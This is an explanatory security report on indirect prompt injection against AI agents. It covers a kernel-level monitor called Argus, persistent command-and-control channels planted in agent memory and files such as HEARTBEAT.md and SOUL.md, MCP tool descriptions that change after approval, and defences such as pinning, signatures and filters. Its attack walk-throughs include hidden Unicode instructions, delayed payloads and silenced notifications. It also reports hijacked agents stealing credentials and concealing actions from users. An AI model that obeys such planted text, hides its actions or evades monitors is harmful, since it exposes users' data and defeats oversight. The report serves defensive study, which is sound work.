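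Linux has a feature called eBPF that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when such events occur. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses it to track the processes an agent starts and the ordinary files it touches. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, go further with Argus, which can also stop an action before it takes effect. Argus works as follows:

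1. It records the task that the user gave the agent. A language model lists the files and servers the task names and what the user wants done with them.
2. It follows every process the agent starts. Reading files and working inside the project folder can go ahead. Sending data over the network, deleting older files, changing files outside approved folders and interfering with other programs all require authorisation.
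3. It compares each of these riskier actions with the user's task and with a list of approved resources, such as software registries. If neither covers the action, a separate language model judges whether it fits the task.
4. It marks any process that opens a sensitive file, such as one holding passwords, and passes the mark to other processes and files that the data reaches. A marked process can send data only to servers the user named, unless the judging model approves another.
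5. If Argus rejects an action, it kills that command but lets the agent continue and try another approach. After ten rejections it ends the session.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. A file the agent reads contains an instruction to upload the user's Amazon cloud credentials. One command reads the credentials and passes them to a second, which tries to connect to an unknown server. Argus pauses the connection attempt, finds nothing in the user's task that justifies it, and kills the second command. The agent can then go back to fixing the test.

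Monitoring on the device can largely get around encryption. Argus works inside the program's encryption library, where it copies the messages the agent sends to the model before the library encrypts them. This doesn't work for programs that build encryption into their own code, but Argus can still get the user's task from the terminal or command line.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with real shell commands in 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. The table gives results for all attacks and for the two groups closest to the remote-server case: attacks with instructions planted in web pages and attacks with instructions planted in search results.

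| Model | All attacks that succeeded, without and with Argus | Web-page attacks | Search-result attacks | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 38.9% | 100% → 53.3% | 100% → 80.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% → 27.9% | 100% → 60.0% | 100% → 66.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% → 36.9% | 86.7% → 80.0% | 100% → 60.0% | 27.9% |

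In the paper's headline result, Argus defended against 74.1% of attacks on average, including attacks that the models refused by themselves. The improvement over no defence averaged 28.6 percentage points, and even that is slightly too high. The detailed results imply that the GPT-5.1 figure without Argus leaves out 15 scenarios in which the attacker tries to disable the monitor, while the figure with Argus includes them. Excluding those scenarios, attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 44.1% of the time under Argus, not 38.9%.

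Argus did best when an attack involved an unusual action, such as running a strange command. It blocked every command-execution attack on GPT-5.1. Web requests and file reads are harder to judge because ordinary tasks involve them too. With GLM-5.2, Argus flagged every harmless task in the web-page group and still let 80% of the attacks through. In six scenarios that probed Argus's own rules, half of the attacks succeeded against three of the four models. But no attack switched Argus off, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before.

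A remote-server attack could also exploit the way Argus grants permissions. Argus trusts what the user types, so if the task asks the agent to contact a server, even just to download a page, Argus permits the agent to send data there. If a victim pastes in a first prompt that names the attacker's server, Argus would approve that server under these rules, and even a process that had opened a password file could send data to it. Kashyap and colleagues exclude direct injection by the user from the attacks Argus is meant to stop. Argus protects better when the first prompt is in a web page, because a server named only there gets no automatic permission.

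Argus runs only on Linux and doesn't cover browser agents, whose clicks and form entries don't show up clearly as system calls. It also can't follow work that a local agent hands to the provider. If a coding agent on a laptop uses the provider's web search, the kernel records the connection to the provider but not the provider's exchange with the attacker's server. A local monitor could record those fetches only if the company turned off the provider's web tools and made the agent fetch pages from the laptop.

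## Remote instructions that continue across sessions

Reprompt's chain of replies ran within one session, so an attacker who wanted more from the same victim later would have needed another click. An attacker can avoid this by getting the assistant to save an instruction. If the saved instruction is to check a web server for orders, one injection becomes a lasting channel:

1. The assistant reads a page, email or document that contains an injection.
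2. It writes the attacker's instruction somewhere that outlasts the conversation, such as its memory of the user, a configuration file or a schedule.
3. Later, a greeting or a timer brings the instruction back into the prompt.
4. The assistant contacts the attacker's server, reads the current orders and carries them out. Steps 3 and 4 can then repeat indefinitely.

Security specialists call this ability to survive across sessions "persistence". It makes scanning the first prompt even less useful, because the user may begin the next session with "hello", as they might with an uncompromised assistant.

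### ChatGPT and the numbered GitHub issues

The security researcher Johann Rehberger built a channel for sending ChatGPT remote instructions across sessions and disclosed it to OpenAI in early October 2024. He describes it in *AI Domination*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

Rehberger put an injection in a GitHub issue, a page where people report and discuss a problem with a project. When a user opened that page with ChatGPT, the assistant saved an instruction in its long-term memory, which carries over into later conversations. Whenever the user then started a new conversation or said hello, ChatGPT opened another GitHub issue and followed the comment it found there. The saved instruction also prohibited any other mention of that page. Rehberger had intended one check a day but chose the more frequent trigger for the demonstration.

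ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had fetched, so revisiting the same address would have returned old instructions. Rehberger avoided this by having ChatGPT keep a counter in its memory. At each check, ChatGPT added one to the counter and opened the issue with that number. Rehberger could then send a new instruction by creating the next issue.

Rehberger used these issues to change the user's name in ChatGPT's memory and to make the assistant generate a picture based on false memories he had planted. To get data out, he needed a second site. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to domains it considered safe. GitHub qualified, but Rehberger couldn't read its server logs. A Microsoft Azure storage address also qualified, and the account owner can see incoming requests.

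Neither address would have looked suspicious in a log. The saved instruction was much more revealing, but it was stored on OpenAI's servers, where software on the user's device couldn't inspect it. Rehberger gives no success rate, and ChatGPT has changed since 2024, so his demonstration is now mainly useful as an early working example of the design.

### Agents that check in on a timer

By early 2026, some agents no longer needed a user to start them. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through chat apps. By default, it also wakes every 30 minutes and works through any tasks listed in a text file called HEARTBEAT.md.

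In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) at the security company HiddenLayer used this file to set up a channel to their server. They had a user ask OpenClaw to summarise a malicious web page. Hidden instructions in the page led the model to download and run a script, which OpenClaw allowed without asking the user. The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md that made the agent visit the researchers' server every half hour or whenever the user greeted it. The researchers later used the channel to steal the user's API keys (credentials that let programs use online services), which OpenClaw kept in an unencrypted file.

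Saving the instruction also gave it more authority. OpenClaw builds the system prompt for each new session partly from files in its workspace, including HEARTBEAT.md. The attacker's text therefore enters the first session as web content, which the model should distrust, but enters the next as part of the system prompt, which the model should obey. A model that correctly ranks the system prompt above user messages will then follow the attacker's text over the user's.

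*OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, from Zenity, another security company, describes a channel that is harder to remove. The researchers planted an injection in a document that made OpenClaw connect itself to a Telegram bot they controlled. Through the bot, they had OpenClaw create a scheduled task in Windows. Every two minutes, the task rewrote SOUL.md, the file that defines the agent's character and limits, adding an order to fetch instructions from an outside address. Removing the Telegram connection would therefore not have ended their control.

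Rehberger returned to the subject in March 2026 with Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, which describes a server of the same name from which hijacked agents fetch new tasks. He connected OpenClaw and two similar agents to it, each by a different route.

| Agent | How the injection arrived | What made the agent check in again |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | In an email, with no action by the user | An instruction in HEARTBEAT.md |
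| Kimi Claw | In a file that the user asked it to analyse | A new scheduled task |
| NanoClaw | On a website that the agent visited | A new scheduled task |

The server sends instructions in ordinary language, and the agent works out the details. In one case, Rehberger asked OpenClaw to open the victim's Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it.

The user may not notice any of this. OpenClaw has a standard reply that ends a heartbeat without notifying them, and Embrace The Red reports that suppressing notifications this way worked surprisingly well. To save money, users often run heartbeats on a weaker model, which is less likely to recognise an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks, but Rehberger found reliable ways around it after some testing. The NanoClaw result is weaker evidence about current models because NanoClaw didn't specify a model, and the software beneath it defaulted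 to an old one, which Rehberger thought was Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Rehberger also reports that compromised agents sometimes carried out only part of their instructions. One OpenClaw agent identified the planted instruction only later, while condensing its daily notes into a memory file. Another eventually stopped following its heartbeat instructions. He doesn't say how many agents he tested or how often each problem occurred, and other researchers can't easily measure the failure rates because he hasn't released the tool.

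An unreliable agent can still be useful to an attacker, because a timer provides many attempts. OpenClaw's default setting gives 48 a day. If an agent had a 10% chance of obeying on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of it obeying at least once in a day would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁸, or about 99%. Real failures are less independent, as the agent that stopped obeying shows. Partial compliance is also a bigger obstacle for long tasks, since an agent might collect a file and never send it.

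### Research demonstrations and criminal use

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, suggests that these channels were unusual before 2026. "Promptware" is their term for prompts that behave like malware, and the kill chain is the stages such an attack may pass through. Of the 36 incidents and studies they examined from February 2023 to January 2026, only two involved command and control through prompts: Rehberger's 2024 ChatGPT demonstration and Reprompt.

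Brodt and colleagues say that command and control requires the attack to have achieved persistence and the application to fetch the attacker's instructions from the internet. They distinguish two kinds of persistence. With retrieval-dependent persistence, the malicious text sits in an email, document or similar source and takes effect only when the assistant retrieves it. With retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in the assistant's memory and enters every conversation, as in the ChatGPT demonstration.

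Reprompt fits neither description, and the survey's table lists its persistence as "session". The attack lasted through many calls to the model, but the survey defines persistence as surviving across sessions. Under a strict reading, Reprompt would fail the first condition, leaving the ChatGPT demonstration as the only case. The second condition matters more to a defender, though, and in both attacks the server could issue new instructions after the injection.

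The survey separately counts attacks that used prompt injection to install conventional malware, such as two demonstrations against Claude's computer-use feature and the coding agent Devin. In these attacks, the malware handled communication with the attacker, so ordinary security software can look for it. The survey also does not credit Greshake and colleagues' 2023 work with command and control, presumably because they showed it only in a mock application.

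The survey covers prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so two in 36 is not an estimate of how often such attacks happen. Roughly half of the 36 had some form of persistence, including Radware's ZombieAgent, which planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. In some of these, an attacker might have needed only to add an instruction to fetch further orders. The count also went out of date quickly, since the HiddenLayer, Zenity and Agent Commander demonstrations followed within about two months. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists HiddenLayer's demonstration as command and control via prompt injection.

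Evidence of criminal use in 2026 is thinner. In July, the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on underground forums were offering tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden injections, from about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* presents these techniques as experimental and notes that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research. Its examples are one-off thefts, and the calendar invitation includes an instruction to delete the prompt after uploading the data, which would remove the foothold that a lasting channel needs. Underhill (2026) wrote in November, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that Proofpoint had not shown that exploitation was widespread.

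*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found malicious skills on ClawHub that the site had not blocked.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) comes closest to reporting a lasting channel, but its account is second-hand, apparently drawn from a July report by the security company Check Point. It describes attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions. Such files would give attackers persistence, but a file of fixed instructions is not a channel to a server. These reports do not establish whether criminals have run such a channel. Few organisations could notice one, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence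 that none exist.

### Traces of a lasting channel

Persistence gives the defender something to find between sessions. Where to look depends on which computer runs the agent.

| Trace | Where it appears | Harmless activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| New memory entry | On the provider's computers for ChatGPT, in a text file on the device for OpenClaw | The assistant saves a user's preference |
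| Changed instruction file | On the machine that runs the agent | The user or agent updates a routine |
| New scheduled task | In the agent's scheduler or the operating system's | The user asks for a daily report |
| Regular outgoing requests | On the local network or in the provider's logs | The agent checks for news or messages |

Embrace The Red recommends integrity monitoring, which can reveal changes to configuration files and skills. The monitor records a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, while the file is known to be clean. It later recalculates the code, and a different result means the file has changed. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, this would have flagged HEARTBEAT.md at the monitor's next check.

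A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the user wanted the change. Agents edit their own notes all the time, so monitoring every file would produce many false alarms. Monitoring is more practical for files that rarely change, which may include SOUL.md for many users. The monitor also has to run outside the agent's control, or a hijacked agent could replace the stored fingerprints. It can catch only the edit that plants the instruction, because once HEARTBEAT.md contains the server's address, the attacker can issue new orders every half hour without changing the file again.

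Preventing the change would be better than detecting it. McCauley and colleagues cite a rule from conventional security that a program cannot modify the instructions it is running. Applied to agents, this rule would stop OpenClaw from editing its own system prompt, skills or tools without the user's approval, and the agent must not be able to turn the restriction off. Users would lose some convenience, since part of OpenClaw's appeal is that it can adjust its own routines. A general-purpose monitor such as Argus might not provide the same protection, because it lets an agent work freely inside its project folder, which could contain the instruction files.

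Rehberger recommended to OpenAI that ChatGPT ask for confirmation before saving anything to memory. The entry in his demonstration would have looked odd to a user who read it, since it contained a web address and an order to follow whatever was there. But *The Promptware Kill Chain* classes confirmation as a measure that reduces risk without preventing exploitation, because people make mistakes. An attacker could also word an entry as a harmless preference. The surrounding program must request the confirmation and show the exact text, because a compromised model could describe the entry misleadingly.

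Confirmation must also cover every way of writing to storage. HiddenLayer's script wrote to HEARTBEAT.md from the command line, so a check attached only to a "save memory" feature would not have run. The survey mentions regularly resetting the system as another option. This limits how long a planted instruction lasts, but also erases what the user wanted to keep, and the next malicious page can plant the instruction again.

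Prompt logging is important for companies, according to Embrace The Red, because without it, understanding why an agent took a particular action is extremely difficult. To be useful here, the log has to include the turns that a timer starts, the pages the agent fetches and its tool calls, since the user may have typed only a greeting or nothing. A full log could show the same address recurring at every heartbeat and let an investigator trace it back to the email that planted it.

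TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden web text becomes a stored "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. A company that keeps its logs for a week would no longer have a record of how such an attack began. Keeping logs longer means storing more private data, and someone still has to examine the logs before they can help stop an attack.

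Regular requests are a familiar sign of conventional malware, so a network monitor could flag a laptop that contacts an unknown server every 30 minutes. Looking for regular requests works less well for agents, because some, such as those on Moltbook, have legitimate reasons to check websites on a timer. Rehberger also expects attackers to make contact less often. A compromised agent that contacts its server every 30 minutes makes about 1,440 requests in a 30-day month, while one that does so weekly makes four or five, too few for a monitor to identify a pattern confidently.

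Once someone has found a compromised agent, a kill switch can disable it immediately, but it can't recover data that has already leaked. Embrace The Red recommends having a kill switch, a way to replace the agent's passwords and keys, and a list of which OpenClaw variants are running and where. Companies need the list because they can't switch off an agent that an employee installed without telling anyone.

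Stopping the agent does not necessarily remove what the attacker planted. In Zenity's attack, the Windows task could keep rewriting SOUL.md while the agent was off, and the agent would load the attacker's instructions when someone turned it back on. Restoring a clean copy of the file would help for at most two minutes. The responder would have to delete the task first, then restore the file and remove the Telegram connection. Zenity also used OpenClaw to install Sliver, a conventional remote-control program that would keep working even if the company uninstalled the agent.

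## Servers that change their content after being checked

Integrity monitoring works for a file such as HEARTBEAT.md because the file is on a machine the defender controls. A remote server is controlled by someone else, who decides what to send each time an agent makes a request. Inspecting the server shows only what it sent to one visitor at one moment. Its owner can change the text later, send different text to different visitors, or wait until a visitor has made a few harmless requests before changing the text.

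### Four ways to pass an inspection

An MCP server gives an agent tools and describes each one in ordinary language. The client requests the list of tools and puts their names, descriptions and input formats into the model's context, so the model can call them when they are relevant. The user typically approves the server once, after seeing some version of this list. A rug pull is a change to a tool's description or behaviour after that approval.

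Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built a server that changes a tool's description between requests. When the client first asked for the tool list, the description said that the tool listed the files in a directory. When the client asked again in the same session, the tool had the same name and inputs, but its description now told the model to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials first, pass them to another tool and hide this from the user. The protocol did not make the client ask for approval again. Rashidi reports the same result for all eight attack techniques, but only this one involved a change after approval, so the finding rests on one case. The test recorded what reached the model's context, not whether a model obeyed it.

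A skill is a package of written instructions that an agent loads to do a task. The instructions the agent follows can change without anyone editing the package, because a skill may contain only a few harmless lines and an order to load the current instructions from an outside address. A marketplace that scans the package finds nothing wrong, and the package's fingerprint stays the same when the remote document changes. Moltbook's setup instructions have this structure, although Moltbook uses it for ordinary updates.

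A website can also show agents content that other visitors don't see, as the hostile site in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude did. This is easy when agents identify themselves. OpenAI publishes the name and IP addresses that ChatGPT uses to visit sites, and an attacker can use them to target those visits. A scanner can copy the name, but it can't send requests from OpenAI's addresses. Researchers are also easy to identify when they follow good practice and announce themselves. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labelled their requests to MCP servers as research. This wouldn't matter for their study of protocol versions, but a hostile server could use such a label to show researchers only harmless content.

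A server can behave well at first and attack later. In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security found someone trying to spread such a server (Fogel, 2026, *Deadbugz*). The server offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, and counted each client's tool calls. After a client's third call, it changed its tool descriptions and prompt templates to tell the agent to look for passwords, keys and other sensitive files and hide the search from the user. The researchers triggered the change with three harmless requests.

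The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects. One account submitted 23 of them in 74 minutes, and 17 added the server's address to a configuration file. A reviewer would have seen only a new server with an innocent-sounding name. When Pillar checked, no project had merged any of the requests through GitHub's normal process, and Fogel doesn't identify any victims.

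A scanner could have caught this server by making more calls, but attackers can raise the number of calls needed by sending the injection less often. If a server sends its injection in a random 1% of replies, a scanner that makes 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of receiving it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If real agents make 10,000 requests, the server still delivers about 100 injections.

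### How often sources change

Several studies measured changes in MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) used the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed tools across releases, and *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test calls to a group of servers for 77 days. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers on the internet with a program called Corvus.

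| Study | What it compared | Main result | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Published versions of 8,900 servers, up to August 2026 | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address, and 4.2% moved to another host | Changes to tool definitions, which the registry doesn't store |
| Bharti | 120 registry snapshots over 89 days | Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description | Changes to tool definitions |
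| *MCPEvol-Bench* | The first and latest versions of tools | Developers modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrew 22.1% | Changes that the server makes between releases |
| *ProbeID* | Answers to identical calls to 16 servers | Seven tools changed their answers while the servers' version numbers stayed the same | Changes in answers to other calls |
| Padilla | Two tool lists from each live server, taken shortly apart | 47 of 414 servers had some form of tool poisoning, with no separate figure for rug pulls | Changes that happen later |

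Corvus comes closest to testing for rug pulls directly. It requested a server's tool list twice, with either a 30-second wait or one tool call in between. It reported a rug pull if a tool's name or the fingerprint of its schema (the formal description of its inputs) had changed without a notice from the server. Padilla's figure of 47 also includes servers with suspicious text in their first list, so it is at best an upper limit on the rug pulls Corvus found. Padilla has not yet measured how accurate each of Corvus's tests is.

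The Deadbugz server would have passed this test because it waits for three calls. Corvus might also have missed Rashidi's example, where the tool's description changed but its name and input format did not. A low count from Corvus would therefore have been weak evidence that rug pulls are rare.

Kraishan's figures cover many more servers, but most of the changes are probably harmless. Kraishan counts 40.6% of the 8,900 servers as having changed "silently", which includes any new version with a reworded description under the same identifiers. The 370 servers that moved to another host look more like rug pulls, because the same registry name now leads to a different machine. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these were malicious and expects most to be routine migrations, but a client can't tell a migration from a takeover using the registry alone.

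Kraishan found that descriptions changed in 36.4% of servers with more than one version, over a period of up to 11 months. Bharti found changes in 3.3% of all servers over 30 days. These rates are not directly comparable because the studies counted different sets of servers over different periods. Both studied the short summary in the registry, which Bharti notes is limited to 100 characters, rather than the tool descriptions that the model reads.

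Changes are also concentrated in a few servers. In Bharti's data, three-quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Yet rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most caught only about 20% of the later description changes among servers already in the registry, and roughly half of all description changes came from servers that had just joined it. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its fingerprint changes and regularly rechecking the whole registry. Neither would catch a server that leaves its registry entry alone and changes only what it sends to agents.

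### Why crawls undercount

A crawl of the public web can count only the pages that show an injection to the crawler on the day it visits. Zscaler found websites with hidden payment instructions, but this doesn't establish how many others show their instructions only to agents, or only on some days.

The expected number of hostile sites that a crawl finds is N × (1 − s) × a × d, where N is the number of hostile sites it visits, s is the share that hide from crawlers, a is the share of the rest that are active at the time, and d is the detection rate for injections that the crawler receives. With 1,000 hostile sites, 60% hiding, half of the rest active and a 90% detection rate, the crawl finds 180. Crawling ten times as many sites would still find only 18% of the hostile ones. Repeated visits would raise a. Visits from the agents' real addresses would lower s, but usually only the AI provider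 can visit from those addresses.

Statistical error margins don't account for servers that change their content after being checked. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for obvious instructions hidden in tool descriptions and found none, which puts the upper limit on the share of servers with such instructions at 0.027%, at 95% confidence. That limit accounts for chance variation, but not for disguised instructions or text that a server fetches from elsewhere when it runs, and Kraishan acknowledges that the result rules out only obvious poisoning.

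### What the MCP specification requires

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. None of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to pin approved definitions, check signatures or ask users to approve a changed tool. Rashidi's study, which predates this version, also found no rule requiring re-approval.

The specification does include some measures that deal with change:

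- Servers must send a freshness hint with each tool list, which indicates how long the client can reuse it.
- Clients can subscribe to notices that a tool list has changed.
- Tool lists no longer vary from one connection to another.
- Clients must treat a tool's annotations, such as a label marking it as read-only, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to Model Context Protocol.

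The first two mainly help clients stay up to date. Rashidi points out that a change notice tells the client to fetch the new list without telling it to get the user's permission. A hostile server can therefore use the same notice that honest servers use to announce improvements to deliver new instructions sooner. The Deadbugz server advertised support for these notices.

The rule against lists that vary by connection could help defenders. A monitor could fetch the list through a fresh, unrelated client and compare it with the list the agent received. This could expose a server like Deadbugz, which gave harmless descriptions to a new client and hostile ones to a client that had made three calls. Both clients would need to declare the same capabilities, because a server can return different tools depending on what the client supports, as Wang and colleagues note. A hostile server could evade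 this comparison by recognising the monitor or by changing the list for everyone at once.

Under the new version, clients should also identify themselves with every request, which makes it easier to single out a particular assistant. The new version will take time to spread. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues probed 1,000 servers from the registry, and 72.9% of the 549 whose protocol version they could observe showed only the older one.

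### Pinning and re-approval

Clients don't have to wait for the specification. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reported in March that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. Rashidi, Kraishan and Fogel all recommend that clients record what the user approved and compare it with what the server sends later. This is called pinning, and could work as follows:

1. The client fetches the tool definitions and shows the user the exact text that the model will receive.
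2. If the user approves, the client saves a copy and calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of each tool's name, description and input format. It also records the server's address.
3. Whenever the server sends a new list, the client calculates the fingerprints again before any of the new text reaches the model.
4. If a fingerprint or the address has changed, the client holds back the new text and shows the user what is different.
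5. The client uses the new definition only if the user approves it. Otherwise it keeps the old one or disables the tool.

Pinning the tool list would have stopped the changed tool descriptions in Deadbugz from reaching the model, even though the server passed a first inspection. But the server also put its instructions into prompt templates, which clients request separately, so a client that pinned only the tool list would have missed them.

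The fingerprint has to ignore differences that don't matter. If a server returns the same tools in a different order, a fingerprint of the whole list changes, so the client should sort the list first. Bharti ran into a similar problem with a scanner that removed surrounding spaces before computing its fingerprints. A later check that didn't remove them wrongly reported 34 of 781 records as out of date.

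However, the client must not remove characters just because they are invisible. If it did so before calculating the fingerprint, an attacker could add an invisible instruction without changing the result. Rashidi hid an instruction in Unicode characters that ordinary software doesn't display. In a simulated approval window, the user saw a short description of a code-formatting tool, while the full instruction reached the model's context. The approval window therefore needs to mark such characters visibly or reject text that contains them.

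Re-approval also depends on users reading what they approve. If tool definitions change as often as registry entries do, a person with 20 servers would see changes in two or three of them each month, and a company with 500 would see changes in about 60. Nearly all of these would be harmless, so users could get into the habit of clicking "allow". Even attentive readers might miss a planted instruction, as the participants in Kao and colleagues' user study did. Showing only the changed words would make changes easier to review. An attacker could respond with a series of small edits that each look harmless, a tactic that *MCP-38* calls gradual behaviour drift. The client should therefore also show the differences from the version that the user first approved.

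### Signed definitions

Pinning reveals that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that adds digital signatures. The developer signs each definition with a private key, and the client uses the matching public key to check it:

1. The client checks the signature. If it is invalid, the client rejects the tool.
2. If the tool is new to the user, the client asks for approval.
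3. If the tool has a new version number, the client asks for approval again.
4. If the version number is the same but the content has changed, the client reports possible tampering and asks again.
5. After approval, the client stores the version number, fingerprint and permissions for the next check.

The signature mainly protects against someone who takes over the server without obtaining the developer's key. It doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, who can sign a hostile definition. In that case, only the request for re-approval protects the user.

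Another gap appears in Bhatt and colleagues' own example, in which a wallpaper tool gets permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, its owner changes the code to search the user's documents for financial information and upload what it finds, but keeps the same name and version number. The tool's definition may not have changed, so its signature and fingerprint would still be valid.

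ETDI addresses this by including a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the tool accepts and the responses it returns. Any change to the contract would then require a new version and fresh approval. But the wallpaper tool could steal documents without changing its contract. ETDI also requires developers to issue a new version when a tool's functionality changes, but an attacker would ignore this rule.

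When a tool runs on the user's machine, the client can pin its code as well as its description. Fogel mentions a counterfeit email package, postmark-mcp, that gained users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy outgoing messages. A client that had pinned the earlier package would have kept running the old code until someone approved the update. Pinning the code doesn't work for a remote server, because the client has no access to it.

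### Fixed copies of remote instructions

For a skill that loads instructions from an outside address, pinning the skill file isn't enough. A company can instead make a fixed copy of everything the skill loads:

1. A reviewer finds each address that the skill tells the agent to read, downloads the text and repeats this for any further instructions it links to.
2. The reviewer checks all of the text and saves it with the skill.
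3. The company changes the skill to read the saved files and blocks the agent from fetching the original addresses.
4. It calculates a fingerprint of the whole package.
5. When the original text changes, the reviewer examines the differences before updating the copy.

The agent then reads the same copy of the text that the reviewer read. It no longer matters whether the remote server changes its text, waits for several requests before doing so, or treats agents differently, because the agent doesn't contact it for instructions. The review still has to catch any hostile text in the copy. Scripts in the package also need to be copied and reviewed, since one of them could download new instructions when it runs.

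Fixed copies work well for installation guides and reference documents, which change slowly, but not for services meant to send new instructions, such as Moltbook with its periodic check-ins. They are also of little use for news, email or search results, because an agent needs the current version.

### Why a pinned tool can still return an injection

A user approves a tool with the description "Returns the open support tickets for a project", and the client pins fingerprints of the description, the input format and the server's address. The tool returns three tickets on Monday, but on Friday it returns three tickets and a note with instructions for the agent to look up the customer's phone number and include it in the next request. None of the pinned details has changed, so every fingerprint still matches.

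The client can't pin the results in the same way, because the tool is useful only if its results change when the tickets do. A stranger could also write the note in a ticket, and an honest server would pass it on.

A strict output format can help with some tools. If the client accepts only a number between −60 and 60 from a weather tool, the server can give a false temperature but can't include an instruction. A ticket, however, needs free text, which can contain anything, including instructions. The current MCP version also lets a server respond to a call by requesting more information. The client then repeats the call with the answers. These requests also arrive as results, so pinning a tool's definition doesn't limit what the server can request.

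*ProbeID* tries to check behaviour more directly, using a gate that verifies a tool before the agent relies on it. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, the gate reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. However, seven tools changed their answers over 77 days, and such changes may be legitimate, so past answers are hard to use as a reference. A server that recognises the test calls could also answer them correctly and inject instructions only during real work.

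## Filtering every fetched response on the AI provider's side

A pinned tool can still return an injection, so a defender also has to check each result. An AI provider that runs the agent can check every reply from the attacker's server before the model reads it. Recognising a hostile reply that looks harmless is harder.

### How a filter handles a tool result

A provider-side filter could work as follows:

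1. The model calls a tool. The provider's system runs the call and holds the result back from the model.
2. The system marks the result as outside content and records where it came from.
3. A detector reads an unmarked copy and scores how likely it is to contain instructions aimed at the assistant.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the system adds the marked result to the model's context.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the system removes the suspicious passage, blocks the whole result or ends the session.

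The filter repeats these steps for every result, including those the assistant fetches without the user's involvement.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* describes a version of this procedure for developers. The application passes the raw tool output to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can answer only true or false to whether the output contains instructions meant to redirect the assistant. If the answer is "true", the application gives the main model an error or a stripped summary instead of the original text.

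Restricting the screening model's answer to true or false is a useful precaution because the attacker's text could manipulate the model, but at worst it would give the wrong verdict. A stripped summary is riskier if a model writes it after reading the injection, because the model might paraphrase the instruction. An error message avoids this, but the user loses anything useful on the page.

In Anthropic's example, the screening model has to judge whether the tool output asks for actions that the user did not request, but it doesn't receive the user's request. An instruction to install a package, for example, is suspicious if the user asked for a summary but normal if they asked for an installation. Developers could add the request to the screening prompt, but this would help less against an attack like Reprompt, where the attacker also wrote the request.

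### Trained classifiers and judge models

The detector can be a small classifier, a model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text to tell them apart. *BrowseSafe* (2025) describes one open-source family, PromptGuard-2, whose models have between 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). These models are small enough for a provider to run on every page an agent fetches.

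A larger language model can act as a judge instead. The gpt-oss-safeguard models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, at least 200 times as many as PromptGuard-2. They take a developer's written policy along with the text to be judged, so the developer can change what counts as an attack by editing the policy, without retraining the model. But running a large model on every response is slow and expensive. A provider could run a small classifier on everything and send only the uncertain cases to a judge, but any attack that the classifier confidently labels safe would never reach the judge.

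TaskTracker, which Microsoft (2025) lists among its research projects, analyses the main model's activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text) instead of the text itself. An attacker can rewrite an instruction to look harmless, but to work it must still change what the model does, which may leave a trace in the activations. Usually only the provider can read these.

### Marking outside text

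Marking helps the main model distinguish fetched text from the user's instructions. Microsoft's technique, Spotlighting, has three versions, each combined with a system prompt that tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text.

| Version | What the model receives | Why it may help |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | The outside text between two randomly chosen markers | The model can tell where the text starts and ends |
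| Datamarking | The outside text with a special character between the words | An attacker can't fake the end of the text, because the marks run all the way through |
| Encoding | The outside text converted to an encoding such as base64 | The text looks very different from the user's request |

The versions differ in how easy they are to implement, how well they prevent injection and how much they interfere with the model's work. Encoding, for example, requires a model that can decode long texts accurately.

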